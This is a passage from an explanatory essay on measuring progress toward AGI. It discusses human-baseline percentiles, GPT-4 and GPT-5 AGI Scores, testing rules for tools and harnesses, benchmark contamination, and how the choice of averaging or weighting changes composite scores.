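| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
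| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

From level 2 up, the comparison group depends on the task. For writing English, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes a large difference for any skill that few people have. In a hypothetical representative sample of 1,000 people, 100 know some calculus, and a system does better than 40 of them. It also does better than the 900 who know none, so it outperforms 94% of the sample. Among skilled adults, it is only at the 40th percentile, too low for "Competent". Burnell and colleagues would include calculus in a broader faculty, which would reduce the difference, but a system with specialist knowledge would still rank much higher against a general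 sample. Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both DeepMind papers, so the change of comparison group happened within one research programme.

Comparing a system with skilled adults avoids giving it credit for beating people who never learned the task, but someone has to decide who counts as skilled. Skilled chess players could include everyone who knows the rules or only those who play in tournaments, and the median player in the second group is far stronger. As the list of tasks grows, the standard also exceeds any individual's breadth, because a system has to match the median accountant, the median translator and the median programmer, each in their own field.

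Morris and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring a system to meet the threshold on most tasks, not all. They don't set an exact share, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as a choice between narrow and general, and they propose five degrees of it.

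The grid still helps show how far apart "human-level" definitions can be. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI", at the 50th percentile, most closely matches many earlier definitions, but they place OpenAI's economic definition nearer to "Virtuoso AGI", at the 99th.

### How many people would pass

Being above the median on all ten faculties sounds like a modest requirement, about what one would expect of an ordinary person. It is actually quite rare. By definition, half of people beat the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share of people who beat it on all ten would be

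(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. One way to model this is to treat a person's score on each ability as G + S, where G is the same for all ten abilities and S is separate for each one. G and the ten S values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero.

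The person beats the median on an ability when G + S is above zero, that is, when S is greater than −G. The person beats it on all ten when −G is smaller than all ten values of S. These eleven numbers are independent and come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the probability of beating the median on all ten is 1/11.

By the same reasoning, a person is equally likely to beat the median on any number of abilities from none to ten. Only two people in eleven would manage at least nine. The table shows what happens with other cut-offs:

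| Percentile to exceed on all ten | Share of people who pass, unrelated abilities | Share who pass, correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 60% | 75% |
| 10th | 35% | 60% |
| 50th | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 99th | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has yet measured the correlations among DeepMind's ten faculties. But unless those correlations are extremely high, most of the human sample would have the profile that Burnell and colleagues associate with significant cognitive weaknesses.

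The calculation also affects how to read their second profile, a system above the median in every faculty. They describe it as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true for each faculty separately. But a system only just above the median would outperform a different half of the sample in each faculty. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, it would beat only about one person in eleven on all ten.

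### Is the standard too strict?

If human-level intelligence means the intelligence of an ordinary human, a test that ten out of eleven people fail is too strict. But with a lower standard, a system could fail the tasks it is given and still count as human-level. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI and invites someone to try it. The system fails both tasks it is given, and its makers reply that most people can't do them either. The paper concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different things, because humans aren't general intelligences.

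A better defence of requiring success on every ability is that a failure in one domain usually means something different in a person than in a machine. Someone at the 45th percentile for memory remembers slightly less than average, whereas GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories, had no appreciable ability to store them. Both are below the median, but only a deficit like GPT-5's would stop someone from learning a colleague's name. Healthy adults rarely have weaknesses that severe, so testers can assume people have some abilities that they would need to check in a machine.

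People also have different weaknesses. In an office, someone with a poor memory can rely on a colleague with a good one, but copies of the same model would all share its weakness. This matters a great deal for whether AI could replace a whole workforce, though less for whether one system is as capable as one person.

These arguments support a minimum for every ability, but not one set at the median, which is more useful as a point of comparison than as a pass mark. A cut-off at the 5th percentile would still catch a system with no long-term memory, and about three-quarters of people would meet it for every ability if the correlations were 0.5. It would also fit Burnell and colleagues' concern with serious weaknesses, since a person slightly below the median can usually do what most people can.

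### How good the human baselines are

All these percentiles depend on someone having tested enough people under suitable conditions and recorded how they did it. In AI evaluation, this often hasn't happened. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports introducing benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

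To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. Participants saw each image for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and they saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. In the main experiment, average accuracy ranged from 67% for people who saw the image briefly and the question only afterward to 81% for people who saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second.

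Few benchmark developers are likely to have limited people to an 80-millisecond glimpse, so this range probably overstates the usual problem. But even with unlimited viewing time, seeing the question in advance raised accuracy by 5 points. Human scores differed much more on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 99%, while participants in the new study reached at most 61%, when guessing would give 50%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the new study used a sample of the questions and reduced each one to two options. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A system that scores 80% could therefore be well above or well below human level, depending on whether the people it is compared with could zoom in.

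Researchers often choose participants just as loosely. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They cite a review in which Kevin Wei and others found small samples, different questions for humans and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

Even a carefully built human baseline may not represent a typical expert. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time and computing budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. When two equally good experts attempt a task, a third who is just as good will beat the better attempt only one time in three. This is a sensible way to set a demanding standard,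 but a system that falls short of it isn't necessarily worse than a typical expert.

Better reporting would fix part of this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why they don't have one.

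A test of all ten faculties also needs many participants. A system truly at the 55th percentile on every faculty could still score below the median of a small group because of who happened to take part. If a separate group of 100 people took the tests for each faculty, the system would score above the median on all ten only about 13% of the time. With groups of 1,000, it would do so about 99% of the time.

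## How systems are tested and what the first results were

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a large set of tasks and print sample questions for each, but they do not supply a test that anyone can download and run. A human tester has to try the system and judge whether it can do the tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a stricter protocol, but their paper has no results for any real system, so the best-known scores on a cognitive definition come from testing by hand.

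### Tasks that people grade by hand

Many of the tasks come from tests that psychologists give to people. In the dual n-back test, a series of images and a series of sounds play at the same time, and the test-taker reports each time the current image or sound matches the one two steps back. A system must score 85% to earn the mark. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it must make fewer than 15 errors. In other items, the test-taker must identify what is missing from a picture (an aeroplane's right wing), or draw as many designs as possible in a minute by joining dots with exactly four straight lines.

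Other tasks come from AI research. A system gets full marks for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. For deduction, it has to reach 86% on a set of logic questions, about as well as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. But for arithmetic, deduction and several other abilities, they call it sufficient if the tester has checked that the system didn't memorise the answers.

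"A Definition of AGI" describes the tasks to test instead of relying on a fixed dataset, because automatic tests tend to cover only part of an ability and descriptions let testers use the best questions available at the time. This will probably help the definition outlast most benchmarks, but it makes progress harder to track. If a tester in 2027 uses harder questions than those used for GPT-5, a newer model could be better and still get the same score.

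The scoring rules are coarse. Visual perception covers five tasks, such as captioning an image and spotting an impossible event in a video. A system proficient at one task scores 2% and a system proficient at all five scores 4%, so a system proficient at four still scores 2%.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues published results for two OpenAI models:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
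|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Induction 2, adaptation 1 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Visual 3, auditory 2, cross-modal 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Hallucinations 4, fluency 2 |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Perception 2, visual reasoning 2, generation 1, spatial scanning 1 |
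| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Voice 1, phonetic coding 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Seven of the ten tests |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** | |

The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. Reasoning and mathematics added another 13. Just over half of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked were in the three memory domains.

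In the table, GPT-4's zero for vision means it has no visual ability, but its zero for reasoning partly reflects where the pass marks are set. To earn the point for planning, for example, a system has to score at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, so a model that scored 80% on both would get the same zero as a model that guessed.

GPT-5 could also have substantial visual reasoning ability despite scoring zero for it. To earn the two points, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of these tests reading the time from clock faces, so a model that failed only that benchmark would get no points. The four points for avoiding hallucinations depend on a single threshold. A system must make things up less than 5% of the time when answering short factual questions without web search, so cutting a model's rate from 40% to 10% would not change its AGI Score.

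Some real improvements barely change the scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got the full 2% for textual working memory, because the test uses short sequences that GPT-4 could already handle. GPT-5 could work with much longer documents, but this earned it only one extra point, under reading comprehension. In the speed domain, both models were quick at reading, writing and simple sums. GPT-5 was slow with images and sound, and when it reasoned at length before answering, the delay counted against it.

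The most striking entry is the zero for long-term memory storage, which the test procedure explains. The tester shows the system new material, such as several faces with names, a made-up cipher, a 3,000-word story or a limerick. After "48 hours' worth of experiences" (a week's worth in some tests), the tester opens a new session, turns off web search and other tools, and asks about the material. It isn't clear what would count as 48 hours of experiences for a chatbot, which does nothing between conversations.

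GPT-5 scored zero on the storage tests because it had nowhere to keep the material. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the current context. Such a model loses whatever it picked up in a conversation when the conversation ends, so its score on these tests is certain in advance. The zero therefore reflects how OpenAI built the model more than how good its memory is. The limitation still matters in practice, because users have to explain the same project again in each new conversation.

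### Capability contortions

Developers work around these weaknesses with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", which use a system's strength in one area to compensate for a severe weakness in another. This makes the system look more general than it is.

Their main example is the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at one time. A model can reread all of last week's work before each answer instead of remembering it. This takes a lot of computation, and a very long context can overload the model's ability to pick out what is relevant. The window can also fill up. A person who takes in 150 words a minute gets through 72,000 in an eight-hour day, so at that rate a window that holds 750,000 words would be full after about ten working days. They suggest that a real solution might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers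 it learned in training) as new experiences come in.

The other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. This reduces hallucinations but conceals two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall facts it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can update.

The best reason to turn such aids off during a test is that each works only on material that suits it. An assistant that writes notes after every conversation will probably record a client's address, but it is less likely to record a remark that nobody expected to matter, and written notes are a poor record of a voice or a face. Several of the storage tests use material that notes handle poorly. In one, the system hears a set of named voices and has to identify the speakers two days later.

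It is harder to say which aids are workarounds and which are part of the system. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, fits the idea of a contortion fairly well, because the model uses its skill with text to make up for weak logic. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, where reasoning time is adjusted automatically, so it presumably had this help on some questions. They criticise long contexts as inefficient and computationally demanding, but a long chain of thought also requires a lot of computation.

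One could reasonably give credit for chain of thought but not for web search, because only web search brings in outside information. The difference is like that between working through a sum on paper and copying the answer from a book. But the testing rules don't follow this distinction. An assistant's own notes also bring in no outside information, since they record what happened to the assistant, yet a test with external tools off would presumably give no credit for them.

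The rules also allow web search for questions about current affairs, such as who the US president is. This exception is understandable, because a model's training data can't include news from after its training ended. But people who follow the news answer these questions by remembering what they learned, so in this one test the system gets credit for using search in place of long-term memory.

To switch parts off, a tester must be able to tell which parts belong to the system's mind and which are tools. A future system might combine several weak models that together have general intelligence. A tester who cut the links between them would wrongly conclude that the system lacked it.

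### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues would test a system with whatever tools its developer has built in, mostly for practical reasons. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, a tester may be unable to separate the parts, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has modules too.

Burnell and colleagues admit that letting systems use tools has drawbacks. A model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events online, a history question no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues offer no general solution and want testers to consider each test separately. Their rule that people get the same tools as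 the machine makes the comparison fairer, but a history quiz taken with a search engine still compares how well people and machines search, not how well they remember.

| Aid | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | On, but the time counts in speed tests | On, as part of the system |
| Long context window | On, but no help once a new session starts | On, as part of the system |
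| Web search | Off for memory storage and hallucinations, on for current affairs | Depends on the test; people get it too |
| Calculator | Off for arithmetic | Depends on the test; people get it too |

These rules can change a system's score. If an assistant with a built-in notebook looked up Monday's instructions in its notes on Thursday and followed them, Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give it no credit for storing them. Burnell and colleagues could count the same behaviour as memory, which fits their principle of judging what a system accomplishes and ignoring how. Hendrycks and colleagues' stricter rules are better for finding out which part of the system needs work.

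Under the rest of DeepMind's protocol, each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The questions should be private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. This is a sensible precaution when the organisation designing the tests also builds systems that will take them. Each faculty also needs tasks in several formats, because a task's layout can affect how well people and machines do more than the ability being tested.

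Burnell and colleagues also want every result to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty comes from poor tasks, and some from doubts about construct validity, the degree to which a test of attention, say, really measures attention. More comes from the systems, since the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will usually pass if asked once, but it has only about a 60% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

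Google DeepMind has since released a benchmark for this problem, a set of 544 simple, everyday questions that test how reliable language models are (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The aim is to find out whether a model gets them right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The benchmark came with a three-week competition and $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still get wrong.

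### What a harness can change

A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it, called a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of games that are easy for people. According to ARC Prize (2026), which runs it, the games reward learning on the fly, exploring efficiently, and setting one's own goals when the objective isn't clear. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning state between requests.

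After each move in a game, the harness sends the model a new request with the updated state of the game. Suppose that on its fifth move a model works out that touching a blue square opens a door. If the harness keeps that reasoning, the model can build on it on the sixth move. Otherwise, the model may have to work it out again from whatever record of the game it receives, whereas a person would remember what they had just been thinking.

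The higher score is therefore arguably the fairer one for comparing models with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another, because a developer can't tune it to suit its own model. The model also contributed to the 99.9%, since a harness that stores reasoning can preserve a good idea only after the model has produced it.

Reasoning kept from one move to the next is closer to working memory, and none of this counts as long-term memory as Hendrycks and colleagues test it. To pass their storage tests, the model would have to recall the rules of the game in a new session days later.

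Other harnesses do more than preserve the model's thoughts. In June 2026, Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The software also converts the state of the game into a form the code can use, so the model tackles each game as a programming problem. This is not quite the task a person faces when looking at the screen. Under Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal tools, the human players would also need a Python interpreter, which most of them wouldn't know how to use.

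### The competition for missing tests

DeepMind announced a competition with its framework and ran it on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues gave entrants from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build tests for any of the five faculties where good tests were scarcest. The two best entries for each faculty would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each.

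The competition's results came out on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article, an opinion piece on a site about no-code software, repeats complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. These complaints are a weak basis for judging the competition, because the article doesn't identify the entry or show what was wrong with it, and a sound benchmark could have a machine-written description.

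*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that zxsimon made with one other person and that won a prize for executive functions. In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new plan. In one game, the model Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake and that it must finish what it had started, and it kept building.

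The Battle Games are a simplified version of Pokémon, with three creatures on each side and a hidden chart of which types beat which. Qwen3-30B, another model, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but then retested the inferior ones. It settled on a choice at around turn 13, just as the game reversed the chart, and this time it didn't explore further. zxsimon attributes the failure to both poor working memory and inflexibility. That diagnosis is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to meet the requirement that a task target one ability, because a tester can't determine from a low score on this game which of the two weaknesses caused it.

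Turn Bench's human baseline consists of five people, which falls well short of the protocol. All five found the Battle Games trivial, but even if five randomly chosen adults all won a game, that would prove little about adults in general. If only 55% of adults could win it, all five people in a random sample would still win about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five people are also too few to provide the percentiles that Burnell and colleagues want.

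The test is expensive to run. It has 800 games (eight variants with 100 scenarios each), and a game could take more than 20 turns, with paragraphs of reasoning on every turn. To save money, the software ends a game as soon as the model can no longer win. In the Farm Games, it also awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy. This probably has little effect on the scores, because models that switched correctly nearly always went on to win. But it means the test mainly measures whether a model changes its plan, and hardly measures whether it can carry out the new one.

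zxsimon is frank about a broader problem, which is that a score depends on how well the prompt brings out a model's ability as well as on the ability itself. Ideally a tester would try many prompts and report the range of results. A benchmark should either closely match the work a system will do or give stable results across different prompts and contexts, and by the author's own account Turn Bench does neither.

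A related idea from the same account may be more useful for testing metacognition. Asking a model how confident it is shows only what it will claim, so zxsimon considered having it bet. Suppose that a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4, and the model may decline to answer. If its chance of being right is p, the expected gain from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. A model that answers is acting as if it were more than 80% sure, and a tester can narrow down its implied confidence by changing the stakes. The method assumes the model is rational, is neutral about risk and tries to maximize its winnings. Those are large assumptions for a language model, but the bets at least test whether its confidence affects its behavior.

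### Contamination and old test items

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results this way. To guard against it, they recommend rewording the questions or asking different but similar ones. A model that solves the original question but fails the reworded version has probably memorised the answer.

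Rewording puzzles is less effective when a company has trained its model on thousands of the same type, because the model would pass the reworded version too. It would have a real skill, but passing would be little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. This is why Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns.

Tests from psychology and education are especially likely to appear in training data, because many of them are old and public. Several of the sample calculus questions come from samples the examiners published, and two of the sample algebra questions come from a 2024 competition whose problems are on a public wiki. GSM8K has been available since 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues also print many of their examples with the answers, so any later model may have trained on them.

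For induction, "A Definition of AGI" avoids the problem by using two private sets of Raven's matrices. This protects 4% of the AGI Score, but outsiders can't repeat that part of the test with the same questions. Burnell and colleagues want all the questions to be private, so they would face this difficulty with every task, and they propose an independent audit to address it. Private questions are also hard to keep secret, because a tester who runs them on a commercial model usually has to send them to the company's servers.

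### When graders disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some of their tasks are more precise than others, and that different people could give the same system different AGI Scores. They think the task descriptions are clear enough for people to grade systems themselves, and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They don't report how closely two graders agree, which psychologists usually check for human tests by having two examiners score the same answers independently.

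Graders will probably agree closely on multiple-choice questions but much less on some of the other tests. Natural speech is worth 2%, and the tester judges whether the voice sounds natural or robotic. Generating images and video is worth 3% and also has no numerical pass mark. A strict grader could have taken four points from GPT-5 on these two abilities alone. The difference between 57% and 58% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but disagreements of this kind could not come close to explaining the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

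## How domain scores are combined into one number

Out of 100 in each domain, GPT-5 scored 90 for general knowledge, 100 for reading and writing, 100 for mathematics, 70 for reasoning, 40 for working memory, 0 for storing long-term memories, 40 for retrieving them, 40 for vision, 60 for hearing and 30 for speed. Its AGI Score of 57% is the unweighted average of these numbers. Other defensible ways of combining them give overall scores from 0 to the mid-sixties.

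### Averages and compensability

With a plain average, a system can make up for a point lost in one domain by gaining a point in any other. Compensability is how far a rule allows this. In a family of averages called generalized means, it depends on a single number, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The n domain scores are s₁ to sₙ. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then undoes the power. For a system with only two domains, scoring 90 and 10, the main cases are:

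- p = 1, the arithmetic mean or plain average: 50
- p = 0, the geometric mean: √(90 × 10) = 30
- p = −1, the harmonic mean: 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18
- p → −∞, the minimum: 10

The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores). The lower p is, the less the score of 90 makes up for the score of 10. If both scores were 50, every rule would give 50.

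The next table applies the same rules to GPT-5's ten scores, to an imaginary GPT-5 that scores 30 for storing memories, and to a system with full marks in everything except storing memories.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30 | Nine domains at 100, memory storage at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 | 0 |
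| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 would add three points to its average and lift its geometric mean from 0 to 54. Raising its reasoning score from 70 to 100 would also add three points to the average, but the geometric mean would stay at zero because the memory score would still be zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That analogy fits the rules in the lower rows of the table better than the rule they use, which is in the top row. But the choice of rule doesn't change which systems count as AGI under their definition, because an average of scores capped at 100 reaches 100 only if every score does. Aguilera Briones accordingly reads the definition as requiring parity in every domain. Letting high scores offset low ones affects only the percentages below 100, which people quote as progress.

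### Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the plain average overstates progress because general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. He doesn't pick one value of p. He calculates the generalized mean for every p from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes its average height (the area under the curve divided by 2). By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with plain averages of 27% and 58%. (He used the first version of GPT-5's scores.)

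Zeros cause trouble for this calculation. If any domain is at zero, the generalized mean is zero for every p from −1 to 0, which is half of the range. Fourati avoids exact zeros by replacing them with a tiny positive number, a floor of one in a million. That is how he gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. The floor has a large effect, as these results for the current scores show:

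| Value used for memory storage | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 30% | 54% | 54% |

The first three rows are all for the same system, GPT-5. Even the floor of 0.000001 is ambiguous, because its effect depends on the scale. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale the floor would give a geometric mean of about 10%. His 16% matches the same floor on a scale from 0 to 1.

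The comparison between models is just as sensitive to the choice of floor. GPT-4 scores zero in four domains, so the floor enters its product four times. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 66 times GPT-4's with a floor of one in a million, but only about four times with a floor of 1%.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect. But the published domain scores move in steps of 10 out of 100, so they can't distinguish a millionth from 1%. His combined measure is less sensitive to the floor than the geometric mean is, but a difference between 23% and 36% is still too large to depend on an arbitrary constant.

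Without a floor, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score about 36%. A system scoring 40% in every domain would get 40% overall and rank higher, although it would be far worse in nine of the ten domains. That ranking is hard to accept as a measure of general ability, even for someone who thinks the missing domain is essential.

Fourati finds some support for his numbers in other benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's percentage depends on how hard its designers made the questions. In Fourati's data, the slightly later GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 88.1% on a test of graduate-level science. Choosing a different benchmark could therefore make the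 plain average look accurate instead.

His method works better when no score is zero. He also applied it to four models from late 2025, using 17 benchmarks. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 67% against a plain average of 72%, so unevenness lowered its score by only five points. Most of GPT-5's fall from 57% to the low twenties therefore comes from one zero rather than from general unevenness.

In the same data, the choice of rule can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain average, 58 to 57, but loses on the geometric mean, 40 to 42. The reversal comes from one benchmark, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. That gap is a good reason to use the geometric-mean ranking when choosing a model to operate a computer, but not when choosing one to help with science questions.

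Fourati goes further and suggests that the domain scores themselves are inflated, since they are averages too. When he uses geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60% to nearly zero and its reasoning score from 70% to 19%. But GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition, and its hearing score collapses only because it got zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. A person with the same results wouldn't be considered nearly deaf. Many of these zeros also come from all-or-nothing pass marks, so they may conceal partial ability. Because geometric means give so much weight to zeros, they need tests that distinguish a complete lack of ability from a near miss.

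### The same dispute over human development

Economists have had this argument about how to score countries. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each scaled from 0 to 1. It was the arithmetic mean of the three until 2010, when it became the geometric mean. According to NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, the change was meant to make an improvement count for more in dimensions where a country has less.

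The change had some odd results. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy. The figure was 51 cents per person per year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, and over 17,000 times as much in the richest. Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that gains in its other scores added little to its index. Ravallion also calculated that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next lowest country.

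Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, uses a simpler example. Suppose a country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income. If its life expectancy score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. Anand also rejects the usual repair, replacing the zero with a small positive number, because the choice of number is arbitrary yet determines the result. He argues that if an index can't handle valid data, researchers should replace the index rather than alter the data.

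Both of Anand's points apply to the AGI Score. The true geometric mean is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it shows no progress from a model that couldn't process images or sound to one that could.

Anand also has a moral reason for returning to the arithmetic mean. He thinks an extra year of life should count the same in a poor country as in a rich one. Nobody has a similar reason to value a machine's abilities independently of one another. Those abilities are useful for doing tasks, and most tasks need several at once. An assistant that remembers every instruction but understands none of them is useless. Some limit on how far a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another therefore makes more sense for AI than for human development, provided that the limit doesn't depend on how the rule handles zeros.

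The rule may also affect what developers work on. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building such indexes, points out that geometric means give countries more reason to improve in their weakest areas. If GPT-5 scored 30 for storing memories, one more point there would raise its geometric mean about three times as much as one more point in general knowledge. With the plain average, both points would raise the score equally, so a developer who wanted a higher score would choose whichever was easier to gain.

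### Changing the weights

Even with a plain average, someone has to decide how much each domain counts. Here are the totals under some alternatives:

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Storing and retrieving memories merged into one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 35% | 66% |
| Those three merged into one domain | 19% | 47% |
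| Storing memories counts double | 25% | 52% |
| Vision and hearing left out | 34% | 59% |

These changes are plausible. An older version of CHC theory had a single domain for long-term memory, and knowledge, literacy and mathematics are arguably all things people learn at school. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) regroups the same published scores, sorting eight of the domains into two components, crystallised and fluid ability. It drops vision and hearing because they belong to neither. With equal weights inside each component, GPT-5 would score 66 for crystallised ability and 47 for fluid ability.

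If each domain could count for between 5% and 15% of the total, GPT-5's score could range from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 is therefore much safer than the claim that it was 57% of the way to AGI.

Weighting every domain equally is still a decision about how much each one matters. The OECD handbook warns that equal weighting can disguise a lack of evidence, and that it counts the same thing twice when two measures largely overlap. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) notes that equally weighted components still contribute unequally to a total if their scores have different spreads. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 had the same scores for speed and for both long-term memory domains, so these three of the ten domains contributed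 nothing to the difference between the two models' totals.

Reynolds also questions whether the scores are in comparable units. Putting two tests on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't make ten points on one equal to ten points on the other. In the AGI Score, ten points out of 100 may stand for half of calculus, or for a fast enough reaction to a flash on a screen. Adding the scores implies that the two are worth the same.

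### Whether evidence could settle the weights

Researchers could justify weights by testing which domains best predict success at real tasks. The OECD handbook recommends checking an index against outcomes it should be related to. For example, countries that score well on an index of technological achievement tend to be richer, as expected.

To estimate the AGI Score's weights from data, researchers would need many systems with results in all ten domains and on the same set of real tasks. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. With two systems and ten unknown weights, countless sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. Testing those two systems on hundreds more tasks wouldn't help. As Reynolds explains in a similar case, a system's domain scores are the same for every task, so they can't explain why it succeeds at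 one and fails at another.

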